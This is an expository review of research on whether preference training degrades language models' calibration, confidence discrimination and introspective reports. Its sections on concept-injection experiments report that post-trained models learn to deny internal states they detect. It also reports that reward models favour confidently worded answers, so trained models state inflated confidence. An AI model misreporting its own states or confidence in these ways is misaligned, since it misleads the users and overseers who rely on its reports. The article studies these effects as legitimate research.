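Comparing different chatbots can't show whether RLHF makes models worse at knowing when they are right, because the chatbots differ in too many other ways. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it was about as confident. Wang found ECEs from 0.083 to 0.526 among 16 chatbots. On tasks that combined two subjects, all 16 had an average confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% right. All of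 them had been through instruction tuning, so these results show that overconfidence is common in chatbots but not which stage of training causes it.

### Overconfident but still informative

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30, and is right 70% of the time in such cases. If training cubes both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, they become 0.93 and 0.07. The model still picks the same option and is right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 23 percentage points. The sharpening described earlier, in which workers' preference for familiar text raises probabilities to a power, would have this effect if the power were 3.

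An evaluator can reverse the change by applying a temperature *T*, which means raising every probability to the power 1 ÷ *T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With *T* = 3, taking the cube roots of 0.93 and 0.07 and rescaling gives back 0.70 and 0.30. The evaluator needs a set of questions with known answers to find the right temperature, but doesn't need to change the model's weights.

The cubing doesn't harm discrimination here. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On questions with two options, cubing turns a confidence of 0.6 into 0.77 and a confidence of 0.7 into 0.93. It raises every confidence above 0.5 but keeps them in the same order, and the AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

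With more than two options, sharpening can change which answer the model is more confident in. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the options on one question, and 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on another. It is slightly more confident in its answer to the first. After cubing and rescaling, its confidence is 0.52 on the first and 0.83 on the second, because the first question's top two options are nearly tied. An evaluator who looked only at the sharpened probabilities might find that discrimination had got worse (or better). But a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities, so the model would have lost no information.

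In other cases, no single temperature can correct the miscalibration. Suppose training cubes the probabilities on history questions and leaves those on chemistry questions alone. A confidence of 0.93 then means a 70% chance of being right in history and a 93% chance in chemistry. A temperature of 3 would correct the history answers but make the chemistry answers underconfident. An evaluator could use a separate temperature for each subject, but only after finding out that the subjects differ, and the real differences may not fit any categories that people can identify.

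A temperature also cannot change which option comes first. If a reward for confident prose has moved a wrong answer from second place to first, as in the earlier table of replies to the vash puzzle, the model will give the wrong answer whatever temperature an evaluator applies to its confidence.

Tied confidence scores are a third obstacle. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), a study of how to pass difficult questions from cheap models to expensive ones, reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Raising 1 to any power gives 1, so no temperature can separate these answers.

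Tied confidence scores can still be well calibrated. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE in that study was at most 4.8% on every benchmark. If 95% of the tied answers are right, an evaluator can relabel them all as 95% confident, which makes them perfectly calibrated as a group. But nobody can use the model's confidence to find the 5% that are wrong. The study did not include base versions of these models, so it doesn't show that RLHF produced the ties.

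Stated percentages have the same weakness. Dai asked leading models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the responses fell on three numbers, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. Some of chatbots' apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore come from the scale experimenters give them.

### Why does training make models overconfident?

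Some overconfidence should appear even if the reward is always correct. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.70 on a set of two-option questions and is right on 70% of them. If the model can't tell which ones it gets wrong, the average reward is 0.7 for the first choice and 0.3 for the second. The formula for ideal RLHF then multiplies the odds of the first choice by exp(0.4 ÷ β). With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 55, which raises the probability of the first choice from 0.70 to 0.99.

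The training is working correctly here, since a model that is 70% sure of an answer gets the highest expected reward by giving that answer every time. But the model's probabilities now reflect how likely it is to give an answer, and no longer how likely that answer is to be true. Repeating the calculation for other starting probabilities shows how well a single temperature can correct this.

| Chance that the first choice is right | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
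|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability after training, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| After a temperature of 5.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The repair is nearly exact for the two harder questions and leaves the model slightly underconfident on the easy one. This may be one reason a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. The calculation does not depend on human preferences, so RLVR should distort a model's token probabilities in the same way.

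Real rewards also introduce errors. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. A model trained on such scores will learn to say "95% sure" more often. Unlike sharpening, this affects the words the model writes. If the model comes to say "95%" about everything, it loses discrimination as well as calibration.

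Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute aligned models' poor calibration to what they call preference collapse. If 60% of workers prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, preference training can push a model to use the majority's style nearly always instead of 60% of the time. They found that this collapse extends to factual multiple-choice questions, where an aligned model puts too much of its probability on a single option.

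Grading that rewards guessing also encourages overconfidence, because developers who train and choose models by these scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose work Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This would teach a model when to answer, but not necessarily what confidence percentage to state.

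Part of the problem may come from the conversation format. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a 2026 study they wrote with others found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The weights and the answer are the same in both cases, so the extra confidence does not reflect more knowledge about the answer. Evaluators who ask a chatbot how sure it is of its own answer may therefore find more overconfidence than if they attributed the answer to someone else.

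Factors other than human preferences may weaken discrimination too. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of thought raised accuracy but made it harder for models to judge whether they were right. Training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones also weakened this ability. The experiments used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so the results may not hold for other tasks.

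### Recalibrating a model, and rewarding it for honest confidence

If a base model is well calibrated and its post-trained version isn't, a developer can use the first to correct the second. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without the right answers. Its method chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models give the same answer. It leaves out disagreements because if the base model chose B with a confidence of 0.6 and the post-trained model chose C, the 0.6 would be little help in judging whether C is right.

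The method can also use a reference model other than the chatbot's own base version. On medical exam questions, it brought DeepSeek-V3's ECE to 6.7% using Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller Google model whose own ECE was 4.4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes another method that does not change the model's weights, and warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. A user who treats 90% confidence as certainty will be misled by about one in ten of those answers, even when the model is well calibrated.

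Developers can also change the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence along with each answer and used this reward:

*reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²*

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum, *p*², when the model states a confidence of *p*. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

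The first part of the formula is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could score better by giving wrong answers. A calibrated model that states 70% confidence would average −0.21, but it would score 0 if it gave an answer that is certain to be wrong and stated 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. They studied RLVR, not RLHF, but their results suggest that developers could avoid much of the overconfidence by changing the reward. The results also count against the idea that human preferences are the main cause, since the right-or-wrong reward did not use them.

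Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, studied a different gap, between the confidence a model states and the consistency of its answers. If a model gives the answer "Lyon" six of the ten times it is asked a question, they take its internal confidence in Lyon to be about 60%. A faithful model would then state about 60% confidence, whether or not Lyon is correct.

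In their method, the model writes several responses to each question and attaches a confidence to every sentence. The training program checks what share of these confidences are close to the internal ones. It also asks the model to predict that share, and scores the prediction:

*Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²*

If half of the stated confidences are close and the model predicted that all of them would be, *Z* is 0.75. If it predicted that half would be, *Z* is 1. When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the program multiplies the part of the learning signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses that it also judged accurately. Across ten tasks, this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and preserved accuracy.

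A model can report its confidence faithfully without being able to tell when it is right. If it gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, it can faithfully report that it is 100% sure. Sharpening would make this more common, because it makes repeated answers more alike without making them more accurate. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues guard against this by also rewarding correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy.

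### A base model and its chatbot compared

Most of the evidence so far concerns calibration, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination. It tested four models: the base model Llama-3-8B, its post-trained version Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one chatbot each from Mistral and Google.

Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. Each question was asked at seven randomness settings, for a total of 224,000 answers across all models. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the model's confidence and sorted the answers into eight groups from least to most confident. The main results use the standard randomness setting.

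The measure is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes:

*metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)*

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and I is the amount by which knowing the model's confidence reduces it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Without further information, whether a given answer is right is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H is 1 bit. If the model was confident about 50 answers, 40 of which were right, and unsure about the other 50, 10 of which were right, then knowing which group an answer belongs to reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. So I is 0.28 bits out of 1, and the score is 0.28. If half the answers in each group had been right, the score would be 0.

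Even uninformative confidence values will correlate with correctness a little by chance. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the average score of the shuffled data from the original score.

### How the result changed

The version of Cacioli's study that people first cited, from March 2026, used a different measure, the M-ratio, which comes from experiments on human perception. In such an experiment, a person might say whether a faint light appeared and then rate how sure they are. The M-ratio compares how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well they should, given how well the person can see the light.

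On science and technology questions, the M-ratio was 1.202 for the base model and 0.788 for the instruct model. Cacioli suggested that RLHF might specifically degrade metacognition in technical subjects.

But a trivia question has no equivalent of the choice between "light" and "no light", because the model can give any answer. Cacioli therefore had to calculate both halves of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness. This forced the ratio close to 1 and made it mostly reflect the shapes of the confidence distributions. Cacioli dropped the M-ratio for this reason in a revision of 15 July. The change reordered the models, moving Mistral's chatbot from last of the four on the M-ratio to first on the new measure.

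Cacioli's April follow-up, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), had already given reason to distrust the science result. It tested the same instruct model on 3,000 new trivia questions. In the first study's number format, science went from the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects to the highest, at 1.352. Arts and literature fell from 1.130 to 0.606. Storing the weights with more precision changed the order of the subjects again.

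Cacioli attributes the instability to the number format, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the science result changed between the two sets of questions while the format stayed the same. AUROC was steadier, with arts highest and science lowest in both formats (0.619 and 0.643 for science). So the instruct model's confidence seems to be least informative in science, but the follow-up had no base model to compare it with.

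A second revision, on 30 July, corrected the scoring. The original program marked an answer right if it matched an accepted answer exactly or almost exactly, so it missed right answers inside longer sentences. If the accepted answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the two strings are about 36% similar by the program's measure, below the 85% it required. Like the scoring errors described earlier, this one could have counted against the wordier chatbot.

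| Metacognitive information, after both corrections | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all questions | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| TriviaQA, science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 |

Correcting the scorer did not rescue the instruct model. Before the correction, the scores for science were 0.240 and 0.162, so the gap grew.

Post-training was associated with a small loss of discrimination on TriviaQA as a whole and an even smaller gain on Natural Questions. If post-training had damaged the model's self-monitoring in general, both scores should have fallen. In the 15 July version, the two models differed by less than 0.02 in arts, history and geography, so most of the subject-by-subject difference was in science.

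The science gap is large enough to matter. In the example with two groups of 50 answers, a score of 0.256 means the confident group is right 79% of the time and the unsure group 21%. A score of 0.140 means about 72% and 28%.

Cacioli reports no direct statistical test of the base model against the instruct model, but the July intervals for all 5,000 TriviaQA questions allow a rough estimate. Only 634 of the questions were about science and technology, which suggests a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference in that subject. The gap of 0.116 would then be nearly three standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for science being the subject that stood out among four. Testing both models on a second set of science questions would give much better evidence.

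Even a real gap would not necessarily mean worse self-monitoring. The instruct model answered more questions correctly, 54% of TriviaQA against 43% for the base model before the scoring correction. When a model improves, it probably stops making the mistakes that are easiest to spot, such as naming a river when the question asks for a mountain. The remaining mistakes are near misses, such as naming the right scientist's rival, where high confidence is more reasonable. The model's confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones less well, even though it had become no worse at judging any particular answer. Cacioli makes this point about the four models as a group, in which the most accurate model had the least informative confidence and the least accurate had the most informative.

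The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several stages. It covers only one pair of small models in a compressed format, and it measures the probabilities the models assign to answers, which chatbot users don't see.

A better test would give both versions the same right and wrong answers to the same questions, so that the mistakes are equally subtle for both, and measure how well each version's probabilities separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Repeating this with the versions of Tulu 3 released from each training stage would show which stage caused any decline.

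In a July 2026 survey, written before either correction appeared, Liu and colleagues report the M-ratios from March and repeat the conclusion that RLHF may degrade metacognition in science and technology. The science gap remains after both corrections, but the measure behind the original claim does not hold up.

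## Does RLHF make models worse at reporting their internal states?

Preference training seems to make models better at one narrow kind of self-report, noticing that an experimenter has tampered with their internal states. Post-training also seems to teach models to deny what they notice. The evidence comes from artificial experiments, the best of which used DPO instead of RLHF, and it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot can explain its own answers.

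### Adding a pattern and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the kind of test described earlier, in which an experimenter adds the pattern of activity for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activity. Because he made the change, he knew what a correct report would be.

Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording a Claude model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for the same request about other words. At the start of a trial, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so half the time. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. In some trials he added the bread pattern at one layer of the network, from just before the question through the model's answer, and in others he added nothing.

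An answer counted as a success only if the model claimed to notice something, named the right concept, and made the claim before writing the word. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the most effective injection layer and strength. No production model claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. In one of the stranger failures, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model replied that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

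The base models did no better than chance. They often claimed to detect a thought when Lindsey had added none, and none of them succeeded more often than it raised a false alarm. Some helpful-only models also had many false alarms, but the helpful-only versions of Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 had clearly more successes than false alarms. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only versions did better.

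These results suggest that post-training can both help and hinder this kind of report. But the helpful-only models also received less honesty training, so refusals may not explain all of the difference. Lindsey could not tell whether the differences among finished models came from pretraining or post-training.

### Gemma before and after post-training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, ran the same kind of test on open-weight models, mostly Google's Gemma3-27B. Their detection rate counts every time the model claims to notice something, even if it names the wrong concept.

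| Gemma3-27B | Claims to detect a thought when there is one | Claims to detect a thought when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Tuned model, weaker pattern | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tuned model, stronger pattern | about 38% | 0% |
| Tuned model with refusals weakened, weaker pattern | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model said "yes" as often without an added pattern as with one, so its "yes" carried no information. The tuned model said yes less often when the pattern was weak, but every yes was correct. Post-training therefore made the reports informative, although the detection rate alone would suggest that it had damaged the ability.

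Greater reluctance to say yes can't by itself explain how post-training changed Gemma's answers. With the stronger pattern, the tuned model detected about as many added thoughts as the base model but had no false alarms. If post-training had only made Gemma more reluctant, the detection rate should have fallen along with the false alarm rate, and no detections should have been left by the time false alarms reached zero.

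The prompt format is a more serious worry, because the base model received a plain-text conversation with no solved examples to show what was wanted. The lack of a chat template doesn't explain the whole difference, since the tuned model kept some ability to detect patterns, with no false alarms, when it was also given plain text. A fairer test would show the base model several solved trials.

Macar and colleagues also found an internal difference between the tuned and base models. In the tuned model, certain features (patterns of activity inside the network) promote the answer "no" by default. An added concept activates other features in earlier layers, and these weaken the first group, allowing the model to answer "yes". In the base model, the main feature that promotes "no" responds much more weakly to added patterns. This suggests that post-training built part of the mechanism, in addition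 to teaching the model to follow the instructions.

Detection also varied greatly by concept. The tuned model detected "garlic" in every trial with the stronger pattern and "silk" in none. Of 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and missed 63 every time.

### Learning from contrasts

Macar and colleagues tested the published versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from before and after each training stage to find out which stage matters. The base and SFT versions had many false alarms and could not tell trials with an added pattern from those without one. The version after DPO was the first that could, and it had almost no false alarms. The SFT version could already hold a conversation, so its failure is evidence that instruction-following alone isn't enough to detect the pattern.

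They then trained their own copies of the SFT version on 5,000 answer pairs from OLMo's DPO data, using the same amount of data but a different kind of training for each copy.

| Further training of the SFT model | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with about half the preferences swapped at random | +0.6 |
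| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

DPO trains on both the preferred and rejected answers, while SFT trains only on the preferred ones. Only methods that compared the two answers helped, so good answers alone were not the cause. Adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't help either (−15.6), and DPO still worked without its usual comparison to the starting model (+12.8).

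The copy trained on randomly swapped preferences could not tell the trials apart, even though it was trained on the same pairs and with the same formula as ordinary DPO. This shows that comparing answers isn't enough if the preferences have no consistent direction. Reversing every preference did more harm than SFT.

A negative score means that the model says "yes" less often when a pattern has been added than when none has, so it still responds to the pattern, but in the wrong direction. The scoring could explain part of this, because it counted garbled replies as "no". If the added pattern garbles some replies, it lowers the detection rate without changing the false-alarm rate.

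The training data didn't need to be about introspection. Macar and colleagues tried eight types of data separately, including code, mathematics and science, and each gave a positive score. Nobody knows why learning to prefer one program to another would help a model notice an added thought. Safety data on its own gave the smallest gain, 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. Training without it gave a score of 11.5, compared with 14.4 when all the data was used. If safety data impaired this ability, leaving it out should have raised the score.

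The effect is also small. The best of these OLMo copies detected and correctly named the concept in only 7% of trials. When the team briefly trained Gemma's base model with DPO on OLMo's data, it scored at most 4.6 points, while Google's tuned version scored 38.2. Google's post-training must therefore have contributed something that this DPO training did not.

### Detection rises when refusals weaken

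Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. They weakened the tuned Gemma's refusal behaviour and repeated the test. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model noticed and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Four other models also improved at their best settings, though OLMo gained almost nothing on average at the strength used for Gemma.

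Weakening refusals may have made the model more willing to say "yes" indiscriminately, but this can't explain most of the gain in detection. If the model had changed 7.3% of all its "no" answers to "yes" at random, that would account for the new false alarms but raise detection from 10.8% to only 17.3%.

But the model may have become readier to say yes on weaker evidence. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, each trial produces some amount of evidence and the observer says yes when it passes a threshold. The measure of how well the observer can tell the two kinds of trial apart is:

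*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With refusals weakened, Gemma's *d′* is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. The ordinary tuned model would have the same *d′* if its false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, which is low enough that a few hundred trials could easily produce no false alarms. Weakening refusals may therefore have lowered the threshold without improving the underlying ability. The base model's *d′* is about zero, so changing its threshold would not make its reports useful.

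This is the best evidence that post-training both creates an ability and suppresses its use, much as a refusal can hide what a model knows about chemistry. It doesn't show which stage of Google's training caused this suppression in Gemma.

Another experiment supports the idea that denial is the obstacle. Macar and colleagues trained five finished models further with DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected answer denied having them. Detection improved in four of the five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Detection improved in all five when the preferred answers claimed only states that play the same role as human feelings. Preferring emotional language caused many false alarms, and preferring tentative language had no effect. Preference training can therefore encourage or suppress these reports, depending on which answers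 the developer prefers.

### Does the pattern itself make models say yes?

An added pattern might make the model say yes regardless of the question, which would look like detection. A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because experimenters measure that rate without adding a pattern. Lindsey checked by adding patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no extra yes answers.

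*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts, using questions closer to the original, and also found no false alarms when no pattern was added. But at one setting where Qwen detected patterns especially well, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other settings, it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. At the better settings, it reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it said yes to any of these other questions, so some of the effect remains, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

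Macar and colleagues found that a pattern and its exact opposite both triggered detection in 23% of 1,000 tests with concepts that Gemma detected well. This is separate evidence against explaining detection as a simple push towards "yes", because if one pattern pushed towards "yes", its opposite should push towards "no".

Models can also detect a pattern without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the real one was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but mostly guess at its content. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matched change to the text they read. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is out of place, which falls short of awareness of their own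 state.

### A signal that fades before the answer

A model may also carry information about an added thought without expressing it in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a pattern to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the pattern before asking about it, so the model had to rely on its stored activity from that exchange.

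The model almost always denied that anything had happened, with a 0.2% probability of "yes" without an added pattern and 0.3% with one. But the team also calculated what the model would have answered if the network had ended at an earlier layer. In these calculations, a strong signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, well after the layers where they had added the pattern. The probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in their much larger models.

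Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop:

- Post-training may have taught the model that people dislike claims to unusual abilities or self-awareness.
- Pretraining may have taught it that such claims are unlikely, because text about AI rarely includes them.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

They didn't test any of these. The obvious way to test the first would be to run the same experiment on the base version of Qwen.

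The wording of the prompt changed the results a great deal. With a document in the prompt that argued that models can introspect, explained how, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% when a pattern had been added and only 0.8% when none had. Without the document, but with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model was 68% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

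This fits the idea that mentioning injected thoughts triggers a learned denial, but other results fit it less well. With the vague question, meaningless filler text helped more than any other document, raising accuracy to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The signal also faded in Llama's final layers, yet that model could report injected thoughts without special help.

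### Can models predict their own refusals?

A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict when its safety tuning will make it refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this with 300 requests, each worded three ways, ranging from plainly safe to clearly harmful. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request. Gondil then made the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction.

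| Correct predictions | All requests | Requests the model usually answered | Requests the model usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover only borderline requests, where a model's behaviour changed with the wording, so its predictions were bound to be worse. Llama mainly erred by predicting refusal too often. Its *d′* was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, so it could distinguish well between requests it would refuse and requests it would answer, but its threshold for predicting refusal was too low.

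The results depend on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80%.

High accuracy here doesn't prove introspection, because a person who had never seen the model's internal activity could also predict that it would explain photosynthesis and refuse to help with a bomb. A better test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour more accurately than an outsider with the same information, but Gondil had no outside predictor for comparison. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first was more accurate, which suggests that it used something the second could not learn from examples. But it struggled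 to predict long outputs such as stories, and the training did not improve its performance on related tasks.

Gondil's study can't show whether preference training improved or weakened self-knowledge either, because it didn't compare models before and after that training. A base model would be a poor comparison, since it doesn't refuse consistently. Gondil suggests that Anthropic's training makes safety rules easier for a model to access than other developers' RLHF does, but the models differ in too many other ways for the study to show that.

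### From added patterns to ordinary self-knowledge

In normal use, people want to know whether a chatbot is unsure, whether it guessed, or why it chose one answer over another. They don't add patterns to it, such as the one for "bread". A model could be good at noticing added patterns and still be overconfident about trivia.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and later asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the reply, the model was more likely to claim that the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model was therefore using a record of its earlier state to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

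But this worked best at an earlier layer than detecting added thoughts did, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which tests how well models can predict and describe their own behaviour, also found that success on one task doesn't simply carry over to another. If the abilities are separate, DPO could improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

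Even in experiments that add patterns, a model that can report an added word may not be able to report other added states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an added state that represented pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked about it in several ways, the model rarely reported it more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

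Preference training has no direct way to make a model report its naturally occurring internal states accurately. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that nobody checks a model's statements about itself against its internal states during post-training. If a model writes "I'm not certain about this", a rater can judge whether the sentence sounds honest, but not whether it matches anything inside the network. To measure how preference training affects ordinary self-knowledge, experimenters would have to choose a state that arises without tampering, such as which of two answers the model is leaning towards, and compare the model's reports with that state just before and just after the training.
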